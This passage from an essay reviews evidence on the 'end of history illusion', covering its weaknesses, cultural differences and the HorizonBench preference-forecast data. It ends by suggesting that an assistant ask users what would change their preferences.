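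Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", a question people could answer without saying in what direction. People still predicted less change than others remembered. This is probably their best evidence, although it depends on memory and there is no panel data to check it against.

Their evidence that the illusion costs people money is weaker. People asked what they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years offered 61% more than people asked what they would pay today to see their favourite band from ten years ago. As Jarrett notes, the second group may have heard the band's later albums or already seen it several times.

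The illusion may not be universal either. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* found it in British participants, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. Some predictions of stability may also be correct. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open and outgoing but expected no further change. This pattern roughly matches average trends in long-running studies.

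The data released with *HorizonBench* could provide the missing follow-up, at least over three months. At the first survey, participants predicted their ratings at each of the six later surveys, and they updated these predictions as the study went on. *HorizonBench* doesn't report how accurate the predictions were. It would be useful to compare them with the assumption that every rating stays the same. If the predictions are no more accurate than that assumption, asking people to forecast their preferences adds nothing to asking what they want now.

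People may still know which of their preferences are likely to change, as they seemed to in the twelve-year study of work interests. The interviewer could also ask what would change a preference instead of when it will change. At thirty-one, Nadia may not have known that she would stop wanting the flat within three years. But if asked what would make her reconsider, she could probably have named a job outside the city, and the assistant would have known to watch for that.
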